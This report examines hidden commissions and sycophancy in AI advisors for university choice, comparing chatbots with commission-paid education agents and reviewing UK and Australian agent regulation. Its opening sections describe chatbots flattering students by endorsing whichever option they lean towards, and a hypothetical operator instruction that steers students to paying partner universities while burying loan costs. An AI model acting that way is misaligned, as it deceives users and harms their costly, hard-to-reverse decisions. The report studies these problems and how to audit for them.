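# Hidden incentives and sycophancy in AI advisors for high-stakes life decisions

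## AI advice on decisions that are hard to reverse

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about a personal decision, such as where to study, which career to enter, how much to borrow or whether to leave a partner. Some are general chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, and others are built for a single kind of decision. Ivy, a free college counsellor for US high-school students, came out in 2023, and The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage* reported that millions of students had used it. Like human advice, AI advice may serve someone other than the person seeking it, such as a business that pays for recommendations. It can also go wrong without such payments, because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of the answers, which can lead the chatbots to agree with users even when this harms them.

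A student choosing between a public university near home and a private one in another state, which would require a much larger loan, might paste both offers into a chatbot and ask which to accept. Many students do something similar. One respondent to the survey reported in EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026) had "asked AI to compare two schools that I was having difficulty choosing between", and then double-checked the answer.

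Suppose first that the private university pays the chatbot's owner for every student who enrols through it, and the owner has told the model to favour partner institutions. Every sentence in the chatbot's answer may be true, but the answer opens with the private university's job-placement rate and doesn't mention the loan until the last paragraph.

Suppose nobody pays to influence a chatbot's advice. A student choosing between a private and a public university writes, "I'm leaning towards the private one, does that make sense?" The chatbot replies that it makes excellent sense and gives five reasons. If the student had leaned towards the public university, it would have given five reasons for that instead. Either way, the student reads a fluent, well-informed case for one option and cannot tell from the text whether it reflects the option's merits or the student's own stated preference.

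### Why bad advice is hard to catch

Someone who follows a bad restaurant tip finds out the same evening and stops trusting the source, but bad advice about choosing a university is much harder to detect. Most people make the choice only once. It takes years and often leaves them in debt, and although students can transfer, they may lose time, money and credits. The results appear slowly, first in a degree and then in a career, and students never learn how the other offer would have turned out. Economists call a service a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after paying for it. Advice on choosing a university fits that description well, as does much advice on careers, large loans and marriages.

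One person's experience reveals little about whether advice was steered. Suppose honest advice gives a student a 70% chance of being satisfied with the choice ten years later, and steered advice cuts that to 60%. Across a whole cohort, that would be a serious harm. To detect it by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), a researcher would need about 350 students in each group and would have to wait the ten years. A dissatisfied graduate has only one outcome to go on, so they can't tell whether it came from bad advice or bad luck.

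Bad advice is slow to hurt an advisor's business because complaints can take years to arrive. Complaints about advice given in 2026 might not start until the early 2030s, after the advisor has served several more cohorts. If the advice came from an AI model, the company will probably have replaced that model by then.

Users catch some errors. In *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), a report by UCAS, the charity that handles UK university applications, 73% of surveyed students who used AI said they had received incorrect information from it. They typically checked the information against official sources such as university websites. Those sources can confirm an application deadline or an entry requirement, but not which of two options is better for a particular student.

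Another adult, such as a school counsellor, might notice that a chatbot's recommendation is lopsided, but often no other adult sees it. Almost a quarter of US schools had no counsellor in 2021–22, according to federal data cited by The Markup. Where there are counsellors, they may not know that a student has used a chatbot. Koppenheffer (2026), in *Students are using AI in college search*, showed survey figures on student AI use to a small advisory board of experienced high-school counsellors, and most of them said the figures did not match what they saw. Few students were asking them to review an AI-generated college list. The panel is too small to show much about counsellors in general, but its responses are consistent with students consulting chatbots alone.

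### Whom the advisor serves

Economists describe advice as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who acts for the principal and usually knows more about the matter. The student is the principal, and the advisor, whether an AI or a person, is the agent. The principal consults the agent because the agent knows more, but for the same reason can't easily check the agent's work.

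A conflict of interest exists when an advisor gains from advice that may not be best for the client. The most common source is a commission, which is a payment or other benefit that depends on the client taking a particular option. A conflict of interest can lead to steering, which means moving a client towards an option because it benefits the advisor or a third party, but an advisor can have a conflict without steering. Disclosure, which means telling the client about the financial interest, reveals the conflict but not whether the advisor steered the client.

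The interest behind an AI advisor's advice is usually a company's. The developer trains the model. The operator, which may be a different company, deploys it as a product and writes its instructions. Those instructions form the system prompt, a text the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally never sees. In the first version of the student's story, the line about partner institutions would be in the system prompt. Colleges can also be involved. The Markup found that more than 150 had offered CollegeVine's chatbot technology to their own students. A student who asks such a tool about transferring elsewhere might reasonably wonder whose instructions it follows.

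Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. One student told UCAS that teachers give more critical feedback on application essays, whereas "AI just wants to please".

The word "beyond" matters most in that definition because a student's own wishes are evidence about which university will suit, and a good advisor should give them weight. One EAB respondent told a chatbot about wanting to stay in state, spend little and live at home, and reported that it "confirmed" a particular college as the right fit. The college may have been the right fit, but the chatbot might have confirmed any college the student named, in which case its confirmation was not evidence of fit.

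Ordinary mistakes are a different problem from hidden incentives and sycophancy. A chatbot may give last year's deadline, or overrate famous universities because the web has more text about them. Such errors can be systematic and do real damage, but they don't depend on who is paying or what the user hopes to hear. A tester can check for hidden incentives by changing only the payment, and for sycophancy by changing only the user's stated preference, to see whether the recommendation changes. Better general knowledge will not fix either problem. A more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes, but it can also argue more persuasively for the sponsor's option.

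### How many people ask

Much of the survey evidence on AI and university choice comes from companies that sell marketing or recruitment services to universities. These companies do more business when universities worry about AI, so their headlines deserve some suspicion. Their figures also disagree, which makes it easier to question any single headline.

The most detailed US survey is by EAB, a company that advises colleges on enrolment. It questioned 5,095 high-school students in October and November 2025 and found that 46% had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% that spring. The sample was 72% female and 63% were in their final year of school, so it represents active applicants better than American teenagers as a whole.

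In the same survey of students, 18% said they had removed a college from their list because of AI results, 34% said their interest in a college had grown, and about a third had discovered one they had not considered. The report gives no figure for colleges added to a list, and it is unclear whether these percentages are shares of all respondents or only of those who used AI in their search. If they cover only AI users, the 18% would be roughly 8% of the whole sample.

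In one survey, a quarter of students said they had ruled out a major because of "advances in AI technology". Given that wording, their answers reflect worries about future jobs at least as much as anything a chatbot advised. Prothero (2026), in *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, incorrectly attributed these decisions to the students' AI-powered research, and the claim has been widely repeated.

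EAB's *The New Path to Enrollment* (2026), a larger survey, found a lower figure. Of 9,516 students who entered college in 2025, 26% had used AI in their search, up from 14% a year earlier. Only 5% put AI among their one or two most helpful resources. EAB attributes the gap between its two surveys to timing. That is plausible because students in the larger survey had mostly finished searching before the autumn of 2025, though the samples also differ in other ways. EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) surveyed 2,515 US parents of high-school students in April and May 2026 and found that 57% had used AI to evaluate or compare colleges for their children.

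British applicants appear to use AI similarly but trust it less. UCAS surveyed 4,306 registered students online in November 2025 and held three focus groups the following January. Of those who used AI, 48% had used it to explore higher education, but only 10% trusted it for important decisions. Among those who had used it to explore higher education, 8% said they would be likely to drop a university after a negative response from AI, compared with 48% after a bad open day.

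Steering at the shortlisting stage could do lasting harm, even to students who make the final choice with their parents. After a visit, an application or a look at the price, students can still reject a college that a chatbot added to the list, but they don't reconsider one that it removed and never find out what they lost. People may also misjudge what influenced them, so the 10% and the 8% reflect only students' own perceptions.

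Estimates of how many international students use AI to choose a university depend heavily on the question asked. IDP, a company whose counsellors advise people on studying abroad, surveyed almost 8,000 students in July and August 2025. *Multiple possibilities now the norm for student globetrotters* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported that 54% of prospective students had used generative AI to help select an institution or planned to, up from 35% a year before. The Koala, an Australian education news site, put the figure for Chinese students at 63%. INTO University Partnerships, which recruits students for universities, surveyed 1,622 newly enrolled international students in the US and UK in September 2025. *The ChatGPT Generation* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only 17% had used AI in their initial search, with mainland Chinese students at 21%. IDP's figure is inflated because it includes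 plans, while INTO's describes students who had chosen months earlier, when fewer people were using these tools. Of the students in INTO's survey who had used AI, 81% found it more helpful than traditional sources such as websites and counsellors.

Keystone Education Group's *The State of Student Recruitment* (2026), the largest survey, also found that trust in AI lags behind use. Its respondents, over 67,000 prospective students in 150 countries, used AI almost as often as university websites but trusted the websites far more. Keystone runs the opt-in survey on its own course-search sites, so respondents were already using a curated listing.

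More people choose a university degree at once in China than in any other country. Some 12.9 million candidates sat the national university entrance exam, the gaokao, in 2026, according to *2026高考咨询Q&A* (陈, 2026), a guide to filling in the application form. Families then have to turn a score into a ranked list of universities and programmes. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reported in July that millions of families had turned to chatbots for this, though that is a journalist's estimate with no survey behind it. One of the people it describes is Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford the consultants that many middle-class families hire, so he used several chatbots as a "new free adviser" for his son. Zhang thought them worse than a human consultant but still very useful, because the family had previously known only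 about universities near home.

Any fair account of AI advice has to consider Zhang. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no advisor. These people are also the most vulnerable to biased advice, because they have no other advisor to check it against.

### Education agents as a comparison

Education agents are people or firms that advise students on where to study, usually for a commission from the institution that enrols them. Some work through sub-agents, who recruit students for them and often have no contract with the institution. Education agents are a useful comparison for AI advisors because both advise on the same decision. Researchers also know who pays the agents, so they can study whether payment influences the advice. Governments and industry bodies have tried to regulate the trade for decades, and there is a record of those attempts.

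In November 2026 Naveen Chopra, founder of the education agency The Chopras, warned a conference that commissions can influence where students are advised to apply, and asked how much universities know about the agents and sub-agents guiding students (Nair, 2026, *The Chopras founder questions the "agent bazaar" as he unveils EduNavigatorX.ai*). Chopra was promoting EduNavigatorX.ai as an alternative, which gave him a reason to criticise the existing market. His admission is still notable because he built a business in that market.

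Unlike a human agent, a model has no personal income, so a commission can't influence it directly. A payment can change its advice only if people change the system, such as by adding a line to the system prompt, choosing different training data, or setting a rule about which pages it retrieves. That is mildly encouraging, because such changes can leave records. But measures aimed at individual temptation, such as training courses and personal codes of conduct, don't work on the model itself and would have to apply to the companies behind it.

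A chatbot can also steer far more people than a human agent can. An agent who steers students may affect hundreds of them a year, and rival agents will be steering in other directions. One edit to a popular chatbot's instructions reaches everyone who uses it, on the same day and in the same direction. If one in ten of the 2026 gaokao candidates relied on a single chatbot, and a sponsor's payment changed the choice of one in fifty of those, the payment would redirect about 26,000 students, and no single family would notice anything odd.

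Steering is easier to test for in an AI advisor than in a human one. An investigator can pose as a student and visit an education agent, but only a few times, and the agent may become suspicious or behave differently from one day to the next. The same investigator can ask a chatbot a question a thousand times, then change one detail and ask it a thousand times more. A client with one decision and one outcome can hardly detect steering, but an auditor with two thousand answers has a fair chance of seeing it.

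Comparing chatbots with education agents is least useful for understanding flattery. An agent earns money when a student enrols, and has reason to indulge the student's hopes mainly when that helps to close the sale. A chatbot may endorse a bad plan even when no sale is at stake, because of how its developer trained it. Commission rules do not address this behaviour, so the evidence on flattery has to come from studies of the models themselves.

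## How commissions shape the advice of education agents

Big Issue's *Education agents* (2023) reported that UK universities usually pay education agents a commission of 10% to 30% of a student's first-year fees. The universities were spending about £500 million a year on agents, who were involved in half of the country's international admissions.

### From contract to payment

Few contracts between universities and agents are public. The University of East Anglia (UEA) released parts of its own after a freedom-of-information request but blacked out the amounts. UEA's *FOI_25-270 Education agent commission clauses* (2025) shows when the university pays and what an agent must prove first.

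With a contract in place, the agent offers students a consultation, which is often free. A counsellor asks about grades, budget and plans, proposes a shortlist of universities, and then helps with the application and the visa. Commissions can influence the outcome most at the shortlist stage. A university without a contract pays nothing, so an agent who lives on commissions has no financial reason to mention it, however well it would suit the student. The London School of Economics was one of 22 UK universities that used no agents at the time of a Big Issue report. Students may ask about the LSE anyway because it is famous, but a little-known university without agents might never come up.

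UEA pays the agency a commission only after the student has enrolled. Within eight weeks of the course starting, the agency sends the university a list of the students it referred. The university checks which of them have registered, and the agency sends an invoice. The agency must also prove that it "supported and advised the student to study at the University", and meeting the student at a recruitment fair isn't enough. The released clauses don't require the agency to say which other universities the student heard about, or why UEA was a good choice. If two agencies have a legitimate claim to the same student, UEA may split the commission between them. If the student withdraws in the first semester, the agency must repay the commission.

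Some universities pay agents much more than others do. The PIE News, a trade publication, calculated in 2022 that Exeter had paid agents an average of £3,529 per student in 2021/22, Kingston £3,055, Durham £2,819 and Kent £1,659. On those averages, an agent would earn more than twice as much for sending a student to Exeter as for sending one to Kent. But the averages cover different mixes of courses and agents, so they don't show what the two universities would have paid for the same student. They are also a poor guide to whether payments have risen. Times Higher Education's *Agents paid an average of £1,767 per non-EU recruit* covered 101 institutions in 2013–14, and its average was slightly higher than Kent's eight years later.

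### Why the worse match can pay better

Suppose an agent can recommend University A or University B to a student. (The universities and all the numbers are invented.) A suits the student better, so the student would probably follow advice to go there and would be less likely to follow advice to go to B.

| | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tuition | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Commission rate | 10% | 25% |
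| Commission if the student enrols | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Chance that the student enrols | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agent's expected income | 1,600 | 2,250 |

The agent expects to earn 650 more by recommending B, the worse match. B remains the more profitable recommendation unless the student's chance of enrolling there falls below about 36%. The agent's expected income is the commission rate multiplied by the tuition fee and the chance of enrolment, so the rate alone doesn't determine which recommendation pays more. If B charged only 12,000, the agent would expect to earn 1,500 from it, less than from A.

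A repayment clause like UEA's gives the agent only a weak reason to avoid bad matches. If no students withdrew from A, 29% of those who enrolled at B would have to leave in their first semester for the two recommendations to pay the agent the same. Most students who are merely less happy at B than they would have been at A stay, so the agent keeps the commission.

Bonuses can make the incentive much stronger. *What universities don't know about their agents could cost them*, a commentary on the website of the British Universities' International Liaison Association (BUILA), describes universities bidding against each other with higher rates, incentives and bonuses. Suppose that once an agent has enrolled 50 students in a year, B raises its rate from 25% to 30% for all of them. The fiftieth student then earns the agent 5,400 in commission plus another 900 for each of the previous 49, for a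 total of 49,500. An agent with 49 students and a week left before the deadline has a very strong reason to judge B suitable for the next person who comes in.

Some agents also charge the student, which people in the trade call "double dipping". Big Issue reported that it was more common in China, where students paid upwards of $1,000 for help with applications and often didn't know that the university was paying too. *Decoding International Students' Experiences With Education Agents* (Craddock and Roy, 2017) surveyed 5,880 people who had applied to have their foreign qualifications evaluated for use in the US. Of the 1,336 who had used an agent, only about one in six had used one with a contract or commission from a US institution, but two-thirds of that group had also paid the agent themselves.

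A flat fee from the student doesn't reduce the agent's financial incentive to recommend B, though a student who pays might expect loyalty in return. If the student in the example pays the agent 1,000 whichever university they choose, the agent expects 2,600 from recommending A and 3,250 from recommending B, so the difference is still 650.

When sub-agents are involved, a master agent holds the contract with the university and shares the commission with the sub-agent who meets the student. If the sub-agent gets 60% of every commission, the expected amounts fall to 960 for A and 1,350 for B, so the sub-agent still earns more from B. The university also knows less about who is advising its applicants. The BUILA commentary describes an anonymous conference poll in which 72% of university representatives said they worked with more than 100 agents. A single contract with an aggregator (a firm that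 manages many small agents) can add thousands of sub-agents. Universities generally don't see what agents or sub-agents tell students.

Bad advice can earn an agent a second commission. *Improving Integrity in the International Education Sector*, an impact analysis published by the Australian government in 2026, describes agents who give students misleading information before they travel, so that the students enrol in an unsuitable course and then want to leave it. The agent can collect one commission for the original enrolment and another when the student transfers to a new provider. The analysis examines a plan to ban commissions on transfers by international students already in Australia.

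### Evidence that agents steer

The example shows that agents can have a reason to steer. Evidence that they do so consists mostly of opinions and personal accounts.

*Agents 'push students to universities that pay the most'* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reports the best-known figures, which come from research that BUILA commissioned with the UK Council for International Student Affairs. Of 105 university staff, 31% agreed that agents push students towards the institutions that pay the highest commission. Of 329 international students who had used an agent, 24% thought their agent was biased towards certain universities.

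Neither figure estimates how often agents steer students. University staff don't normally sit in on consultations, so they were judging from what they had heard or inferred. The students were in the room but couldn't know what the agent would have recommended if every university had paid the same. Their answers also cover more than commissions, because agents might favour a university where several of their earlier students had been happy. And some students won't have noticed being steered, so the true share could be higher or lower than 24%.

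The researchers called it "very difficult" to get evidence either way. They pointed out that agency owners negotiate commissions with universities, and that the counsellors who talk to students rarely know the details. This is a good objection to the idea that counsellors compare commissions and recommend whichever university pays more. But an owner who knows the rates could still tell counsellors which universities to present first, or set enrolment targets for particular ones. The counsellors could then steer students in good faith. An AI model is in a similar position if its operator has told it to favour partner institutions without saying why.

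More direct accusations come from testimony. According to the Australian analysis, a parliamentary inquiry heard that some agents direct students to courses that are unsuitable for them but profitable for the agent. A professional association also told parliament that agents' misinformation had led students to leave their original courses and hop between others. In Canada, World Education Services' *Agent Rules Are Unclear to Students* (2026) also accused some intermediaries of steering students towards an institution because it offers a lucrative referral fee, but gave no figure for how many do. Naveen Chopra's warning, reported by Nair, is also testimony. The University of Bedfordshire, which pays commissions, acknowledges the risk on its website, telling students that agents earn commission and that this "may influence how they advise you" (Nikula and Raimo, *The Agent Quality Framework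 and the optics of compliance*, 2026).

These witnesses come from different countries and have different interests, so they are unlikely to all be wrong. Their accounts show that steering happens, but not whether it affects one student in fifty or one in three.

*Navigating Education Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, draws on contracts, application documents and interviews with only eight Chinese students and eight current or former agency workers. Students and agents often both wanted the student to get a suitable place. But agencies also took advantage of knowing more than their clients, which the paper attributes to the profit motive. Many Chinese agencies also earn money from students' fees, so this isn't necessarily evidence about commissions.

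It is also unclear how many students know about the payments. According to the Australian analysis, students are often unaware of them, but only about 12% of the agent users in Craddock and Roy's survey were unsure how their agent was paid. Both findings could be right, because most of the agent users in that survey had hired independent agents, whose income came from the students themselves. Others may have been wrong about how their agent was paid, since a student who has paid an agent $500 could easily assume that the agent earns nothing else. University websites don't always explain the payments. Nikula and Raimo looked at the websites of about 40% of the 135 universities that had pledged to follow the UK's voluntary framework for managing agents, and around a third gave no explanation.

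The actual payments are even harder to find. The University of Hull (2025) refused a freedom-of-information request for its commission rates and annual spending on agents, saying the figures were commercially sensitive. It withheld even the total, because a competitor could combine it with student numbers and published fees to work out the rates. In 2022, 19 of the 129 universities that The PIE News approached refused to share any information. The highest rate cited, the Australian analysis's 50% of a student's annual tuition, is based on media reports, and no official body appears to have measured it.

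### Separating suitable choices from induced ones

Transfers made up about 9% of international enrolments in Australia in 2024, according to government enrolment records. Unlike most of the evidence about agents, this figure is a measurement, but it includes transfers of every kind. Some students move because their plans have changed or their first course was poor, and others because an agent wanted a commission.

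The government's analysts tried to separate "genuine" transfers, in which students look for a course that fits them better, from "non-genuine" ones, which agents induce for money and which are not expected to benefit the student, but the data did not allow it. If agents helped 1,000 students to transfer, for example, the records would look the same whether the agents had induced 100 of those moves for money or 900.

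The analysts dealt with this by assuming that every transfer was genuine. This was a cautious choice for their purpose, because it makes a ban on transfer commissions look worse for students than it would if some transfers were harmful. But it also means that the most detailed government study of these commissions doesn't estimate how much agents steer students.

The two categories also leave out some cases. An agent may suggest a move purely for the commission, and the student may still end up on a better course. Another student may insist on a bad move that no agent encouraged. The analysts' definitions conflate whether the payment caused the choice with whether the choice was good for the student. Only the first question determines whether the student was steered, but the harm depends on both.

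To measure steering, a researcher would need to know what a student would have chosen if every university had paid the same commission. Comparing universities that pay high and low commissions doesn't reveal this. A little-known university may have to offer agents more, and one with falling enrolment may raise its rate. Agents may send many students to a university that pays well because of the commission, or because the university is cheap, easy to get into and quick to answer emails. If they send few, the university may be paying well because students don't want to go there.

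A researcher could learn more from a sudden change in one university's commission. If the university raised its rate in March and nothing else about it changed, the researcher could compare the shortlists that one agent gave similar students in February and April. The researcher would need the commission rates and the shortlists, including the universities that students turned down. Under a law that Australia passed in November 2025, education providers will have to report how much they pay each agent in total and how many students the agent recruited. Officials will be able to calculate an average commission per student, but they won't see the shortlists.

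Even the Australian ban may not settle the question. If transfers fall after commissions stop, the students who stayed will include both those whom nobody pushed to leave and those who wanted to leave but had no help. The analysts had so little evidence about how students would react that they assumed a third of agent-assisted transfers would continue with an agent, a third would go ahead without one and a third would not happen. They also noted that there is little research on whether agents match students with what they want, or on how commissions affect this.

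### The case for commission-paid agents

Most students who use agents do so for practical reasons. The Chinese students interviewed for HEPI's *The effect of education agents on prospective Chinese students* (2020) were preparing for English tests, doing internships or attending classes when they started their applications, and agents saved them time on a complicated process. In Craddock and Roy's survey, 45% of agent users said they didn't know enough about how to apply to US colleges. Much of the information was available only in English, and a visa interview at an embassy can be daunting. In the BUILA research, 88% of university staff thought agents were effective at advising on visas, and 70% thought they were effective at screening out false academic documents.

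Students want agents' recommendations as well as their help with paperwork. For *The role of education agents*, Yang repeatedly interviewed ten Chinese students as they applied for UK master's courses through agents. The services they valued most included choosing universities and programmes, evaluating their transcripts and producing application documents.

Agents tend to see themselves as closing the gap between what students know and what they need to know. Yang and colleagues interviewed 16 consultants in nine Chinese cities in May 2020 and found that the consultants tried to keep applicants informed and reassure them during the pandemic. Liang, Yang and colleagues interviewed 27 agents in China for *Understanding the role of student recruitment agencies* and describe the agencies as serving both universities and students. These are mostly agents' accounts of their own work, so they are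 weak evidence that the advice was good, but they make it hard to believe that agents do nothing but sell.

Commissions also let agents help people who could not pay for advice. Among the students in Craddock and Roy's survey who had not used an agent, 20% gave the high cost as a reason. A third of the clients of agents who charged students directly paid more than $1,000, and these clients complained mainly about quality. So an agent without a commission avoids that conflict of interest but isn't necessarily a better advisor. However, two-thirds of the commission-paid agents' clients in the survey had also paid them something, which weakens the argument about access.

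The harm from steering depends partly on what the student would have done without the agent. In the invented example, the student who goes to B is worse off than one whose agent recommended A. But a student who would otherwise have missed the deadline, or never applied abroad, may be better off at B than with no help.

Reputation restrains some agents. In the same survey, 55% of agent users had found their agent through personal recommendations, including from friends, family and teachers, so an unhappy client can cost an agent future business. In the example, A becomes the more profitable recommendation once each student enrolled at B costs the agent more than 1,300 in lost business. That is most of what the agent expects to earn by sending one new client to A. In a town where families discuss their agents with each other, one bad placement might well drive away a client. A large agency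 that finds its customers through advertising is less likely to lose business this way.

High satisfaction doesn't show that reputation is working. Although 83% of the agent users in Craddock and Roy's study were satisfied, most of them had used independent agents, and a student can be pleased with a helpful, punctual agent who recommended the wrong university. A new benchmark for agents based on student feedback has the same problem. Six large Australian education providers had joined it by October 2026, according to *Australian universities back new benchmark for education agents* (Martin, 2026). Students can say whether an agent answered their questions and got the visa application right, but few can judge whether a university missing from their shortlist would have suited them better.

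## Codes of practice, disclosure rules and commission bans for education agents

The invented agent in the commission example expected to earn 650 more by sending a student to University B than to University A, which suited the student better. Governments and universities have tried four ways to protect such a student. Under a code of practice, the agent should recommend A regardless. A disclosure rule lets the student know that the agent has money at stake, and a reporting rule lets a regulator see what B pays. A ban removes the 650 by stopping B from paying commission. Under the other three measures, the agent still earns more from B, so they help only if the agent has scruples, the student is wary or someone acts on the reports.

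### Codes and training for agents

Four British organisations, including BUILA and the British Council, run the Agent Quality Framework, which provides codes, guides and training for institutions that recruit through agents. In December 2023 they invited universities to sign a pledge to uphold the framework's four principles: informed choice for students, good governance of agents, ethical and competent practice, and transparency and accountability. Universities UK described the pledge as partly a response to government concern about "unscrupulous education agents" (*BUILA and UUKi announce the launch of the Agent Quality Framework pledge*).

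*The National Code of Ethical Practice for UK Education Agents* (2025) requires agents not to let bias or a conflict of interest compromise their judgement, and to declare conflicts to all their clients. The UK doesn't license education agents, so the code applies to them mainly through their contracts with universities. The University of Edinburgh, for example, expects its agents to follow the code as part of their contract and requires them and their counsellors to complete certified training. Training can teach counsellors more about visas and courses, but it doesn't change how much each university pays agents.

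Bradfield College, an independent school in England, has published the text of the pledge. The pledge includes a commitment to write the code into agents' contracts, but it lists auditing whether agents follow the code only under "recommended actions".

The University of East Anglia (UEA) was one of 28 early signatories named in BUILA's *UK Agent Quality Framework Universities' Pledge*. Eighteen months later, someone asked about its progress in a freedom-of-information request. UEA replied in *FOI_25-141 Agent Quality Framework Pledge* (2025) that it had not implemented every element and had no planned date for doing so. It worked with 199 agents. Their contracts referred to the code, but the clauses were advisory, and UEA did not yet check whether agents endorsed it. It checked training every quarter, and 76.4% of the agencies had passed the British Council's course. It did not know how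 many people worked for its agents, and it left the training and monitoring of sub-agents to the agents who used them.

UEA was planning to add checks that year, and it gave these answers before the government made the framework compulsory. It may also have been more candid than other universities. UEA said it had received no complaints about agents since signing the pledge, but this is weak evidence that agents weren't steering students, who can hardly complain about steering they don't notice. Nikula and Raimo, whose review of university websites appeared in May 2026, add that applicants may keep quiet for fear that a complaint will harm their application.

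According to *Recruitment agents*, a briefing by the law firm Doyle Clayton, the Migration Advisory Committee recommended tighter regulation of agents, and a White Paper then proposed making the AQF a condition of sponsoring student visas. The condition took effect on 7 April 2026 through UK Visas and Immigration's *Student Sponsor Guidance* (2026). Sponsors that use agents must have committed to the framework's key principles, and must keep evidence of how they manage agents in line with it and the national code. But the recommended actions are optional; sponsors "may want to consider" them. Nikula and Raimo argue that this wording lacks force, and that universities could display the AQF as a promotional symbol without changing what they do.

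UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the part of the Home Office that licenses sponsors, can put a university on an action plan for an isolated breach. For a serious breach, it can revoke the university's licence, which would end its recruitment of students on sponsored visas. It is less clear when UKVI would use these powers over poor management of agents. UKVI's *Student sponsor compliance* (2026) does not include this in its long lists of example breaches, though the lists are not exhaustive.

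UKVI also assesses each sponsor's results every year. Since June 2026, a sponsor normally fails if UKVI refuses 5% or more of its students' visa applications, or if fewer than 95% of the students who get permission to study enrol. At least 85% must also complete their courses, rising to 90% in June 2027. A university that fails gets an action plan and loses at least a tenth of its usual visa sponsorships, which gives it a good reason to drop agents who send people with no intention of studying.

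These thresholds do little to prevent steering, though. A student whom an agent has talked into B instead of A will probably get the visa, enrol and graduate. If the student realises the mistake and moves to A, B's completion rate won't fall, because UKVI leaves students who switch institution out of the calculation.

Australia also regulates agents through the institutions that hire them. Guidance from the Australian Department of Education makes education providers responsible for ensuring that their agents declare conflicts of interest and take reasonable steps to avoid them. A study for the International Education Association of Australia (IEAA), an industry body, found this approach inadequate. *IEAA report lays out roadmap for reforming agent regulation*, in The PIE News, reported the study's finding that "private, bilateral arrangements" between providers and agencies largely determined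 agent quality, and that the study called a basic national register "essential". The study also called for routine site visits to providers and better use of student feedback, according to Times Higher Education's *Force agents to register, international educators tell Canberra*.

Some agents want to go further. *AIECA backs mandatory agent accreditation as Hill signals regulatory rethink* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the agents' body AIECA supported compulsory accreditation. Julian Hill, the assistant minister for international education, was open to reform but didn't want a costly licensing scheme. Accreditation could let an authority shut a dishonest agent out of the whole market, whereas a university can only end its own contract. It would also keep out cheaper rivals, so established agencies also have a commercial reason to support it. The IEAA researchers also looked at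 Australian travel agents, who moved to voluntary accreditation after 2014. A voluntary scheme would be easier to set up, but BUILA's *Raising the bar* describes the travel agents' experience as cautionary.

Australia's new student-feedback benchmark is a milder measure. Martin reported that it is meant both to evaluate agents and to provide stronger evidence of what they contribute to international education. These aims could conflict if the feedback is negative.

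### What students learn about the payment

Universities that sign the AQF pledge promise students "clarity" about their commercial relationships with agents, and the recommended way to provide it is to promote a general guide to choosing an agent. The pledge doesn't require universities to publish commission rates, or agents to tell a student how much they would earn from a particular enrolment. UEA said that it told students agents receive commission, but that it did not require agents to disclose their payments or incentives.

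Most of the universities in Nikula and Raimo's review listed their agents, but they often called them "approved" or "official" without saying that the university had hired them to recruit students. Students dealing with a sub-agent could rarely tell whether the university oversaw that person at all. Some links were broken, and the two reviewers had trouble finding certain information even though they knew what to look for. Universities with higher entry requirements did no better than the rest. In reply to a reader, Raimo agreed that a clear website doesn't prove that a university manages its agents well.

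Even a clear statement that agents earn commission would not help the student in the invented example much, because it is equally true of A and B. The student would need to know that A pays 2,000 and B pays 4,500 to see which one the agent might favor.

Australia's government considered relying on better-informed students but rejected the idea. The plan, one of three options in *Improving Integrity in the International Education Sector*, was for officials to run information sessions, hand out fact sheets and encourage students to ask agents about their commissions. Officials thought this was highly unlikely to change the behaviour of unscrupulous agents and providers, who had strong financial reasons to carry on. People in the industry told them that good agents already regulated themselves and that bad ones would have no new reason to change. The plan would also have depended on students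 and reputable providers taking part.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. If students refused bad advice, dishonest agents would earn less from it, whatever their motives. The officials cited no test of whether better-informed students would refuse it. They also did not consider requiring agents to tell each student, when giving advice, how much the agent would earn from each option. Their reasoning is therefore a stronger objection to leaflets and information sessions than to disclosure in general.

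### What regulators learn about the payment

British universities have had to tell the Home Office more about their agents since April 2026. Before a student can apply for a visa, the university creates an electronic record called a Confirmation of Acceptance for Studies. If an agent helped recruit the student, the university must name the agent in that record, even if it has no lasting contract with them. If a sub-agent was involved, the university names the main agent instead, so the record may leave out the person who advised the student. It also leaves out advisors students hired themselves, unless the university used them for recruitment too.

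With these records, the Home Office could compare agents by how many of their students get visas or turn up. Universities are less certain to benefit. According to Times Higher Education's *Share agent 'bad actor' data with universities, Home Office told* (2026), the department had allegedly refused to commit to telling universities which agents were "bad actors".

Australia asks for information about money as well. Its November 2025 law, the Education Legislation Amendment (Integrity and Other Measures) Act, also introduced new definitions of "education agent" and "commission", which took effect on 1 April 2026. The Australian Department of Education's *Ban on the payment of agent commissions for onshore transfers* describes a commission as any benefit, monetary or not, that a provider gives to an agent or an agent's associate in connection with recruiting, advising or assisting international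 students. This includes bonuses, gifts and free services. Whether someone is an agent depends on their work, not their job title, so a recruiter on a casual or fixed-term contract with a college is an agent, but a permanent employee of the college is not.

Providers enter their commission payments in PRISMS, the government's database of international students. TEQSA's *Education agents and commissions*, a notice from the higher-education regulator, says the entries must be complete and accurate and that providers should keep records showing how they comply. Providers must also tell regulators if they own or control an agency, or if an agency owns or controls them. Failing to report this is an offence even if it was an honest mistake, according to ICEF Monitor's *Australia moving to wider sharing of education agent data* (2026).

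Providers report only totals for each agent, so the data can hide the incentives that matter most. Suppose a college pays an agent A$500,000 for 200 students. It may have paid the average of A$2,500 for every student, or A$1,500 for each of the first 150 and A$5,500 for each of the last 50. Both arrangements produce the same report, but the second gives the agent far more reason to push the last 50 students towards the college.

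Providers will be able to look up agents they don't work with. ICEF Monitor expects the data to include visa refusals, course completions, transfers and some information about commissions. A college could use this to avoid an agent whose students keep dropping out. It could also find out what its rivals pay and offer more, so sharing the data might push commissions up. Students won't see the commission data, which is available only to the department, the regulators and the providers.

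### Australia's ban on commissions for transfers

Australia's government announced in October 2023 that it would ban commissions to education agents for students who transfer between providers after starting their studies in the country. It changed the national code for education providers in January 2026, and the ban covers students the new provider accepted after 31 March. Providers can keep paying commission instalments for students they accepted by that date.

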